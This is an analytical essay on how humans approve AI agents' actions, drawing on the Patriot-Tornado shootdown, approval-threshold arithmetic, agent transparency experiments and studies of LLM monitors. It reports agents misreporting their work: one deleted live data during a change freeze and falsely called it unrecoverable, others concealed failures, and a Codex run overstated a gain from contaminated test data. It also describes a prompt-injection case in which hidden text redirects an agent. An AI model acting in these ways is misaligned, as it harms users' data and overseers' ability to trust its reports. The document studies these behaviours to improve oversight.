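At Level 1, the crew perceived the symbol correctly. Their Level 2 mistake started in the computer, because a symbol for an anti-radiation missile is already an interpretation of speed, height and direction, though a person can read it as quickly as a plain measurement. Endsley and Kiris had warned about this kind of merging of measurement and interpretation in fighter cockpits. The crew's Level 3 projection followed from the label, since anyone who believed that a missile was heading for the battery would expect it to hit.

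The IFF check gave the crew little independent evidence, because the absence of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria for labelling something a hostile missile. A friendly aircraft with an IFF fault also fails to reply, just as a missile does. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in the war and that many training exercises had revealed the same weakness. Treating the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy was therefore the one clear misinterpretation made by the crew rather than the computer, although their procedures encouraged it.

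The crew lacked several pieces of information that would have counted against the label.

| Missing information | Why the crew didn't have it |
|---|---|
| An encrypted IFF reply | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and its crew didn't know |
| An unencrypted IFF reply | The battery's equipment did not contain the codes that coalition aircraft were using |
| A wider picture of the aircraft in the area | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
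| The Tornado's later flight path | The crew fired before it changed |

Loading the missing codes might not have saved the Tornado, since a failed power supply could have stopped both kinds of reply, but the board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. It also thought that the crew would have been more likely to identify a friendly aircraft with faulty IFF if they had understood the wider situation. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track once the Tornado's flight path changed.

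The aircraft's crew also didn't know that their IFF wasn't working. They had checked that its switches were in the right positions, but some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew had no reason to follow it because they thought theirs was working. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of failure.

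The display also did not show how often such a label was likely to be wrong. When real missiles are rare, software can identify almost every aircraft correctly and still often be wrong when it reports a missile. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. At a hypothetical error rate of one friendly flight in 10,000, software that recognised every real missile would have produced nine correct labels and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its missile labels would have been wrong. Those nine were ballistic missiles, whereas the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. If the enemy fired fewer anti-radiation missiles, an even larger share of those labels would have been false.

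The crew's training gave them little reason to think this way. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The computer's criteria were also general, because the designers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The crew did look for other evidence, but the check available to them gave the wrong impression, so "automation bias" does not fully describe the result.

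The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the aircraft, and that the accident had no single cause. The board listed those rules among the contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the training, the missing communications, both sides' IFF and the routing of aircraft near the batteries. The Defense Science Board examined this accident and two other Patriot friendly-fire incidents. It judged the system's largely automatic operation poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft, and called for more operator involvement and control.

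This crew already decided whether to fire, so greater control alone would not have helped them. The Defense Science Board also asked for changes to software, displays and training, and for better situational awareness across the air defence system. It used that term for the sharing of information between radars, aircraft and command posts, which had failed and left a battery "very much alone". The British board similarly linked the term to the missing communications equipment. The phrase is useful in both cases because it refers to a connection that somebody could repair. It would be wrong to say that the crew lost awareness, since they never had the wider picture.

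Closer attention would probably have prevented the death in Tempe, and the Air France crew had a working speed display and a stall warning before their situation became desperate. Nothing in the Ministry of Defence's account suggests that the Patriot crew were distracted or missed anything on their screen. They could have studied the symbol for the whole minute without finding a reason to doubt it. Other people had the evidence that it was a Tornado, and the crew could reach them only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

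## What an approver must know

The Patriot crew in Kuwait could not tell from what they saw whether the computer's label was right, because they would have seen the same symbol and the same missing IFF reply for a missile as for the Tornado.

An approval is well grounded if the approver bases it on information that would have looked different had the action been wrong. The developer in the database example had no such information, because the prompt would have shown the same command for the test database. If the prompt had included the database's address but the developer had clicked without reading it, the approval would have been just as poorly grounded.

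### Clicks, trust and audits

A recorded click shows only that someone pressed a button at a certain time. This can help settle who is responsible, but the log entry is the same whether the approver spent two minutes checking or was on the phone. When Luo and Leon-Garcia tested their prototype, a script approved every request at the human checkpoints so that the tests could run unattended. In a supply-chain scenario, the script gave about nine approvals per run, and the audit log recorded them all. Luo and Leon-Garcia labelled the approvals as scripted and made no claims about human judgement, but without that label the log would have looked like evidence of careful oversight.

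Trust in the proposer doesn't make an approval well grounded either. An approver can use an agent's good record to estimate how often to expect a bad request, but not to identify which requests are bad, because the record is the same for every request. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed trusted their tool but said this didn't mean it did what it claimed.

An audit may uncover the information the approver lacked, but only after the decision. If a mistake is easy to undo, checking afterwards can replace approval, and many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked this way. After an irreversible deletion, an audit can only help prevent similar mistakes.

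Few checks separate good actions from harmful ones perfectly. For example, checking a database's name may mislead an approver if a live database has "test" in its name. An approval is better grounded the more often the check gives a reassuring result for good actions than for harmful ones. The check needs to be more reliable when the stakes are higher.

### How much risk to accept

Suppose an action brings a benefit B if it is good and does harm H if it is bad, both measured against what happens if the approver refuses. If the probability of harm is p, approving gains on average

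(1 − p) × B − p × H

This is greater than zero when p is below B / (B + H), so that fraction is the highest risk an approver should accept.

In the database example, suppose clearing out old test rows gains 1 and destroying customers' records loses 200. The threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5%. If 1% of such requests are harmful and the prompt looks the same whether or not a request is harmful, the approver still faces a 1% risk, about twice the threshold. Approving would lose about 1 on average (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01), so the approver should hold the request until they know more.

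Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful, and a good request is ten times as likely as a harmful one to pass the approver's check. Among the requests that pass, there is 1 harmful request for every 990 good ones. Passing the check therefore lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%, and the approver may proceed.

The table covers 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The check's assumed pass rate is 95% for good requests and 9.5% for harmful ones.

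| Approver's rule | Good actions approved | Harmful actions approved | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 9,900 | 100 | −10,100 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve if the check is clean | 9,405 | 9.5 | +7,505 |

Checking a request gains about 0.75 times the value of a good deletion, so the check is worthwhile if the approver's time and effort are worth less than that. It stops 495 good requests and 90.5 harmful ones, so most alarms are false. But about 15% of the stopped requests are harmful, roughly thirty times the threshold, so it is a mistake to approve one because the last few alarms were false.

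With these figures, a clean result only has to be slightly more than twice as likely for a good action as for a harmful one. Sometimes the approver needs no check. If the harm were only 4, because someone could restore the rows in a few minutes, the threshold would be 20% and a 1% risk would be acceptable.

Refusing to act can also be dangerous, so high stakes don't always call for caution. If letting a real missile through would have done as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft, B and H would have been equal for the Patriot crew and the threshold would have been 50%. Under the hypothetical error rate used earlier for ballistic missiles, nearly a third of the labels were false, so firing would have been the better choice. Holding fire would have been better if real anti-radiation missiles were much rarer.

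A second check helps only if it can fail independently of the first. The Patriot crew's IFF check repeated one of the computer's own criteria, so it added very little. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that a language model reviewing another model is not an external verifier if it sees the same misleading context. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had a second agent assess the first one's conclusions. This is more useful if the second agent inspects the database directly rather than reading the first agent's summary.

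Approvers rarely know any of these numbers, and an attacker who can influence the agent may make harmful requests more common. The calculation still shows which facts could change the decision.

### From the decision to the information

Goal-directed task analysis, the interview method behind Endsley's SAGAT questions, can also help designers decide what a display should show. It starts from the person's goals, because an analyst who started from the current task would learn mainly about the current screen. The developer's current task is to read a command and press a button, so analyzing that task would suggest that the display needs only a command and a button.

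The approver's goal is to get the work finished without damaging anything else. They must decide whether this action should go ahead now, in this form. To decide, they need to know what the action will do and what it will act on (Level 1), whether this is what they wanted (Level 2), and what will happen if they approve or refuse it (Level 3).

A full analysis would require interviewing people who approve such actions, and its details would differ between a database and a bank transfer. The table applies the same steps to the database example, with invented details. In this example, the developer has asked the agent to speed up some slow tests.

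| Level | What the approver needs to know | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact action | Delete every customer account created more than two years ago |
| 1 | Its target | The live database |
| 1 | The current state | 48,000 accounts match, and 3,100 of those customers have ordered something this month |
| 1 | Who or what prompted it | A step in the agent's plan, rather than text in a file or message the agent read |
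| 2 | Fit with the task | The tests don't use the live database |
| 2 | Departure from the plan | The plan names the test database |
| 2 | Authority | The developer may clear test data but may not delete customers' accounts |
| 2 | Evidence independent of the agent's claims | The agent calls the accounts unused, but the order records show otherwise |
| 3 | Consequences | Customers can't log in or see their orders |
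| 3 | Reversibility | There is a backup from last night, but nobody has tried restoring it |
| 3 | Uncertainty | Nobody knows which other programs use these accounts |
| 3 | Alternatives | Delete the rows from the test database instead |
| 3 | Cost of refusing or waiting | The tests stay slow for another day |

No approver could study thirteen items for every request. The designer can settle some of them in advance, for example by denying the agent access to anything the developer has no authority to change. Software can look up others and display them only when something is unusual. The approver mainly needs the items that could change the decision.

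Independent evidence is among the hardest items to supply. If an agent has mistaken the live database for the test copy, it will probably describe it as the test copy, so the same mistake produces both the harmful command and the reassuring description. Agents can also make a situation sound worse than it is. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a July 2025 incident on Replit, a service for building software, in which an agent erased live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies during a freeze on changes. The agent then reported that the change could not be rolled back, but a restore worked.

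An agent's own report is some evidence if its reports are usually accurate, so the slides' conclusion that it is not evidence is slightly too strong. But the approver shouldn't count the report as a separate check. Practitioners seem to know this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of the 115 respondents expressed doubt about what agents claimed to be doing. One interviewee stepped in whenever an agent claimed to have done something but didn't show the changes.

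No common standard requires a prompt to include any of this. Luo and Leon-Garcia knew of no widely adopted protocol defining how an agent pauses for review, what context the reviewer sees and how the agent resumes. They mention one proposal, Agent-to-Human, and say such efforts are at an early stage.

### The database prompt rewritten

Besides the command and the two buttons, a better prompt would include facts that software reads from the connection, the database and the approved plan. The table shows what the developer would see in each case.

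| Line in the prompt | Agent connected to the test database | Agent connected to the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Delete customer accounts created more than two years ago | The same |
| Agent's description | Removes unused accounts | The same |
| Database, from the connection | Test | **Live** |
| Accounts that will be deleted | 1,200 | 48,000 |
| Customers among them with orders this month | 0 | 3,100 |
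| Comparison with the plan | Matches | **The plan names the test database** |
| How to undo it | Rebuild the test data, five minutes | Restore last night's backup, which doesn't contain today's orders |
| If you refuse | The tests stay slow | The same |

The command and the agent's description are identical in the two columns, so neither could have revealed the mistake. Each line that differs would give the developer a reason to stop, and one may reveal the mistake when another doesn't. For example, if the live database had a misleading name, the number of accounts and the recent orders would still look wrong for test data.

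Checking the database's name alone may be enough. If nine in ten live databases have names that identify them as live, and every test database has a name that identifies it as a test, then a name that doesn't say "live" is ten times as likely when the deletion is harmless. This is the check used in the earlier calculation, and it takes a few seconds.

The prompt could state the decisive facts in its first two sentences: "This will delete 48,000 customer accounts from the live database. The approved plan names the test database." The developer can then refuse without understanding the rest of the agent's work. But people may stop reading such sentences after fifty harmless prompts.

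### A deletion that went ahead

Alexey Grigorev, who founded an online community that teaches data engineering, lost a live database in a similar way. He describes the loss in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes every resource in that file.

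Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform started to create everything again. He stopped it and had the agent delete the duplicates, telling it to leave the live system alone and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across in an archive, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. The agent then suggested running "destroy" instead of deleting the duplicates one at a time. He thought this made sense because he didn't know that the state file now listed the live system.

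The command and the agent's reason for it would have been the same a little earlier, when the file listed only the duplicates. Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew what the command did in general, but he didn't know what it would do with this file. A fresh list of what the command was about to delete would have included the live database, and he had asked for such a list before the earlier deletions.

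He also wrongly believed he could undo the deletion. When the website went down he stayed calm, because the system made a backup every night. But deleting the database had deleted its backups too. Amazon, which hosted the system, still had a hidden copy and took 24 hours to make it available to him. He had assumed a much smaller H in the threshold than the real one. He now exports a nightly backup to separate storage and has turned on deletion protection.

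Fortune (2026) attributed the incident to a setup mistake that led the automation to misidentify the real system, but left out that Grigorev had misidentified it too. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in a collection of AI incidents, attributes it to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. Grigorev relied on both the agent and his own memory of what the state file contained. He doesn't blame the agent, and thinks the main problem was that it could reach the live system at all.

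### Approving plans and approving actions

A person approving a plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later step if that detail hasn't been decided yet. The UT Austin slides give the example of a teacher who tells an agent to "fix grades and notify everyone". The agent works out which grades to change, what to change them to and whom to notify only as it goes along, so the teacher has approved the goal without seeing any of the new grades.

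Likewise, the plan in the database example was correct, and it would have looked the same whether or not the agent later connected to the wrong database. The developer could therefore have good reasons to approve the plan without having any to approve the deletion.

Plans are still worth approving because they can reveal early that the agent has misunderstood the task. The research prototype in *Magentic-UI* (2025) has users edit a plan with the agent but also checks individual actions. A language model reads each proposed action and the history, then decides whether a person should approve the action. It is instructed to require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, such as submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase, and in uncertain cases. An ordinary web search can go ahead without approval. This check helps decide when to ask the person, but the person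 still needs the right information to answer.

Some evidence suggests that decisions made in advance are a weak substitute for reviewing each action. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote beforehand blocked fewer actions that overstepped the agent's task than either human approval or automated review of each action. Rules are more general than plans, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about plans.

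Approving actions one at a time can miss harm that depends on earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. To recognise the problem, the approver must know that the file contains the raw rows and that the user wanted to send only the totals.

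Hossain and colleagues propose that the prompt quote the user's restriction word for word and take the exact tool, file and recipient from a trusted record rather than from the agent. It should also state the combined effect in one place and link to the events behind that statement so that the approver can check it. In the invoice example, the prompt would say that the attachment contains data from the raw rows and would go to the auditor. This gives the approver much of the understanding needed at Level 2, but the approver still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

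The study tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The last column of the table applies the approval rates to a setting in which only 1% of requests are harmful.

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Harmful share of approvals at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60% |
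| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48% |
| The user's restriction and the full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28% |

With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 200, the threshold is about 0.5%. Approvers who saw only a short description would be above it and do worse than if they refused everything. Seeing the exact details would bring them just below it, and seeing the restriction and history as well would bring them further down. The extra information also slowed decisions, from a median of about 16 seconds with the short description to 39 with the full history.

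The groups were small, and the volunteers saw a harmful request half the time, so they may have been more suspicious than people who see one in every hundred requests. The last two prompts presented the same facts differently, and the difference in their results was too uncertain to establish that stating the effect helped. The overall pattern still supports the view that an approver needs to know the restriction and the history.

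### Checking again before the action

An approver decides based on current conditions, which may change before the system acts. The UT Austin slides therefore recommend that an approval cover one exact effect on one exact state. The system first prepares the complete request, including the target, the values and any preconditions, without carrying it out. It then computes a digest, a short code that changes if anything in the request changes. The approval applies only to that digest, works once and expires after fifteen minutes. Just before acting, the system recomputes the digest and rechecks the preconditions. If either check fails, it stops and prepares a new request.

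In one exercise from the slides, an agent is ready to publish grades for 120 students, and one score changes after the approval. If the digest covers the file of scores, it no longer matches and the system stops, even though the other 119 scores are unchanged. This may irritate somebody who has just corrected a typing error, but the system cannot distinguish a correction from a mistake, so a person should look at the new score.

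A digest of the command alone can't reveal a change in the command's target. Suppose the developer correctly approves the deletion of 1,200 accounts from the test database. The connection then drops, and the agent reconnects using an old configuration file, which points to the live database. The command hasn't changed, so the digest would still match. The system would catch the error only if it also rechecked the database's address or the number of matching accounts.

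The system has to allow some changes. A busy database may gain a few accounts every minute, so requiring an exact count could block every action. A designer might let the system go ahead if the number has risen from 1,200 to 1,210 but not if it has risen to 48,000. The address should still match exactly.

The state file had already changed when Grigorev agreed to the deletion, so his knowledge was out of date and rechecking after approval would not have saved his database. A prompt therefore has to show the current state at the time of approval, even to someone who checked it recently, and the system has to confirm before acting that the state has not changed since.

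### What practitioners weigh

Salerno and colleagues also asked practitioners what affects their decisions about agents' requests, and 107 of the 115 survey respondents answered these questions. The answer options came from the interviews, so the survey shows how common those considerations are but could have missed others.

Practitioners pay most attention to what the action can affect and how much damage it could do. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to approve a request that only reads information, and 81.3% were more willing if the agent's access was clearly limited. But 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator access. About two-thirds (67.3%) were less willing to approve a request that didn't match what they had asked for.

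One interviewee's agent had asked to delete the computer's entire C drive, even though the agent was running in a confined environment. The interviewee asks why a deletion is necessary and, if there is a good reason, prefers to do it by hand. They also keep backups to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings for actions that can't.

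These considerations are sensible and cover much of what the task analysis calls for, but they help only if the approver has the facts right. In the survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to approve a request in a controlled or isolated environment, which is where the developer in the database example believed the agent was working. An approver who follows this rule needs, above all, to verify the environment. Favoring requests that only read information is also less safe than it seems, because in the invoice example, reading the raw rows was the first step towards sending them out.

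Respondents who checked only part of a request often chose a part that could look normal even in a harmful request; 31.8% checked the named file and 25.2% checked the command or title, all of which looked normal in the invoice example. More than half (57.0%) were also more willing to approve requests if they trusted the tool or its maker. Trust is a reasonable basis for estimating how often requests are harmful, but it doesn't show whether a particular request is harmful.

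Practitioners also distinguished what an agent is allowed to do from what they wanted it to do. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed other projects too. Every change was within the agent's permissions, so an approval prompt that checked only permissions would have shown nothing wrong.

Refusing a request can also leave the approver uncertain. While fixing a fault, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had set. An agent that finds another way after a refusal may be doing what its user wants, if the user objected only to one risky step. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that approvers be able to specify what they are refusing. An approver might forbid an agent to read a file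 of passwords but let it look for another solution, or forbid any solution that requires the password.

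## Whether explanations and activity records help people find errors

The developer in the database example could have read the agent's activity record before answering the prompt. An activity record is the log of steps, reasons, summaries and screenshots that an agent shows its user. Designers hope that these records and the explanations in them will let people catch mistakes without redoing the work. The idea is older than today's agents, and much of the early research on it concerned military robots.

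### The agent transparency model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, adapts Endsley's three levels to describe what a machine should show its operator. It defines agent transparency as how well an interface helps the operator understand the machine's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning.

| Level | What the display shows | In the database example |
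|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | Delete old rows from the test database |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | Old rows slow the tests, and test data has no lasting value |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, with the chance of success and the uncertainty | The tests will run faster, with a 95% chance of success |

Endsley's three levels build on one another, but an operator may not need all of them. Someone in a hurry might manage by knowing only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

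Chen and colleagues expected transparency to reduce trust in some cases, since people should trust a machine less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. The aim is for operators to accept the machine's good suggestions and override its bad ones. The researchers also expected extra information to add to the operator's workload, and suggested using graphics and ready-made predictions to limit how much operators have to read.

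The model covers only part of what an approver needs. As Chen and colleagues point out, Endsley's levels concern a person's knowledge of the whole situation, while theirs concern what a person needs to know to understand the agent. Every entry in the right-hand column of the table accurately describes the agent's basis for acting. The developer could understand all three entries and still approve the deletion of customers' records, because the developer shares the agent's mistake. A developer who already knew that the agent was connected to the live database would spot the problem in the first line.

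### Experiments with military robots

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants direct a team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report, made the agent's first choice wrong. Always accepting the first choice would therefore have been right in 15 of the 24 missions.

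Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the display became more transparent. They took no longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload.

This is encouraging, but the set-up favoured explanations in two ways. First, participants got the evidence against a bad plan from a source other than the agent, so they could compare it with the agent's reasoning. For example, if the display shows that the agent chose a route for speed, an operator who knows that the commander wants the vehicles to stay hidden can see the conflict. Second, the agent was wrong so often that participants had good reason to check it.

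*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment that measured people's awareness of a robot directly, using SAGAT-style questions. Participants watched a simulated landscape for threats while keeping track of the robot, which carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when the display included its predictions as well as its current state and reasons. The effect was modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. The questions did not test whether people would catch the robot's mistakes.

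Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this work. Chen, Barnes and colleagues wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara reviewed five studies for the Australian defence department's research agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017) and called the findings "not clear-cut". Information about the agent's reasoning generally helped, but in some experiments adding more of it made performance worse. Helldin and colleagues (2014) found that information about sensor accuracy helped participants classify targets but slowed them down and increased their workload, two drawbacks that Mercado's group did not find.

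People's opinion of a display is also a poor guide to its value. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested another display for controlling unmanned vehicles. Showing uncertainty seemed to make the display less usable but improved performance.

### Checking a web-browsing agent

In most of these experiments, the agent proposed a plan or a simple action. An agent that browses the web may take dozens of steps before it answers, and its user often comes back only at the end. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of this kind of agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, whose activity record lists the plan, every action, periodic summaries and browser screenshots.

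In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to leave the agent unattended and return to it. They could edit its plans, take over the browser and try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The participant accepted a record that didn't match the cart |
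| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent most often estimated a youth ticket price it couldn't find |

The agent estimated the youth price in six attempts at the aquarium task. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

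A participant who noticed a mistake but couldn't correct it still ended up with a wrong result, so these figures are not rates of missed errors. The study also had no group without an activity record, so it can't show how much the record helped. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

The second study therefore compared three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A citation summary justified the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. A specification summary listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with ticks beside those the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions behind the answer, such as the family bringing no guests to a museum. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct.

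| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants judged wrong answers least accurately with the flowchart, which emphasized the agent's process most. But the researchers used different tasks for each summary, so the flowchart's errors may have been harder to find. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23.

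For the third study, the researchers combined the specification summary with the full record in a new display. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with a version of the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
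|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. Participants who found an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference was 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after a correction for the small sample. It is written as −0.65 because the new display took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

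With only 12 people, the intervals are wide. The new display might have made judgements considerably more accurate or somewhat less accurate, and the gain in speed might be due to chance. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, by a small margin. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by one person as if they came from different people.

Based on counts calculated from the published averages, participants judged 24 wrong answers with each display and caught 13 (54%) each time. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because participants rejected no right answers with it, compared with two with the standard display. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 70%, a study would need about 140 judgements of wrong answers per display, nearly six times as many as this study had.

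The change in confidence could matter more than the gain in speed. With the standard display, people who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.0 on average if it was right and 3.6 if it was wrong, so a participant who felt unsure had some reason to look again. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 for right answers and 4.8 for wrong ones, so feeling unsure was no longer a sign that the answer might be wrong. But participants missed only 11 errors with each display, and a larger study might not find the same pattern.

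### Why a reasonable process is convincing

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by the way the agent had worked. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. This is weak evidence that an answer is right. In the aquarium task, a sensible process would be to find the price of each ticket, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. If the agent estimates the youth ticket at $20 when it costs $30, the savings will be wrong by $40, but a flowchart of the steps will look the same.

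A flaw in the agent's process is still a good reason to doubt its answer. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had a child. People go wrong when they take the absence of an obvious flaw as proof that the agent carried out each step properly.

People can make the same mistake with evidence. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they saw screenshots supporting them, and in the third study many checked the arithmetic but missed an error elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. The presence of citations is weak evidence of accuracy, because a wrong answer can have as many as a right one. Readers can find an error by opening a citation and seeing that it doesn't support the claim.

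An agent's account may also fail to match what it did. In the one wrong pizza order, the participant believed an activity record that listed three items added to the cart, when the cart contained only two. Mitchell and colleagues also point to evidence that an agent's stated reasoning can differ from what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. For an approver, a false account of actions is usually a more urgent problem than a false account of reasoning, because the person buying the pizza needs to know what is in the cart but not why the agent chose a particular button.

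A summary can make a false account more convincing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their summaries by hand but followed the agent's record, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the summary showed it with a green tick. This was realistic, because software that summarised only the record would make the same mistake. The tick looks like the result of an independent check but only reflects what the agent recorded. The researchers suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

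Omissions are even harder to find in a record of actions. The agent missed the tuna recipes because it did not scroll down, but no step in its record showed this. One participant complained that citations led users along the agent's path and gave them no way to check the answer against other sources. Another could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

### Evidence the approver can check

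An explanation persuades by making a conclusion seem sensible. Checkable evidence lets the approver compare the conclusion with something the agent didn't write, such as the contents of a shopping cart or a website's response. But the few relevant items are hard to find in an activity record that may be very long.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can monitor a coding agent's work and pick out decisions that the user should verify. The researchers built three tests with 100 examples each. In the first, they deleted rules from a program's written requirements, and the monitor had to find behaviour that the requirements no longer specified. In the second, they changed five behaviours in a program so that it contradicted its documentation but still passed its existing tests. In the third, they cut off real coding sessions just before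 the user objected to something, and the monitor had to identify the decision that led to the objection.

The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph method organises the activity record before the monitor reads it. A program that uses no language model divides the record into pieces and links each piece to its source. For a coding session, it groups the user's request with the agent's actions and responses. It also keeps each command with its result, so the monitor can compare what the agent wrote with what happened. The monitor has to cite the pieces that support its finding, and the user can open them.

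All eight monitors found relevant evidence in the real sessions more often with the organised record than with the raw one. The best two improved from 55% to 61% of sessions, so even they often failed to find it. The researchers also gave three monitors 50 sessions containing a decision that the user should hear about and 50 without one. The last column of the table shows what the results would imply if 10% of sessions contained such a decision.

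| Monitor | Record | Flagged when it should | Flagged when it shouldn't | Correct share of flags at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | Organised | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% | 12% |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 54% | 16% | 27% |

Luna flagged almost every session, so its high detection rate means little. GLM-5.3 improved most with the organised record, but it still missed nearly half of the decisions that mattered, and almost three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms at the 10% rate. A user who treated the absence of a flag from GLM-5.3 as approval would run a considerable risk.

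The monitors usually had the evidence they needed when they failed. Sun and colleagues traced the failures of these three monitors on the real sessions, and in every case the decisive evidence was in the material the monitor had read. In the other two tests, the same was true of about 70% to 80% of the failures they traced. In a person, failing despite having read the evidence would be a Level 2 error.

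The researchers also ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on five research tasks, once with a review procedure based on the graph and once without. In one task, the agent had to improve a program that sorts items into categories. The best new version classified 90 of 120 test items correctly, compared with 86 for the original. However, it had trained on 80 extra samples, eight of which were altered copies of test items. Without the review, the agent reported the improvement and recommended the new version. When it used the review procedure, it traced the samples to their source, disclosed the problem and kept the original.

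The score of 90 was accurate in both runs, and "more training data improved the results" would have been a plausible explanation for it. The origin of the samples cast doubt on the improvement. In another task, the agent reported that a connection to an outside service worked because all four checks had passed, but the program had reused a stored response without contacting the service.

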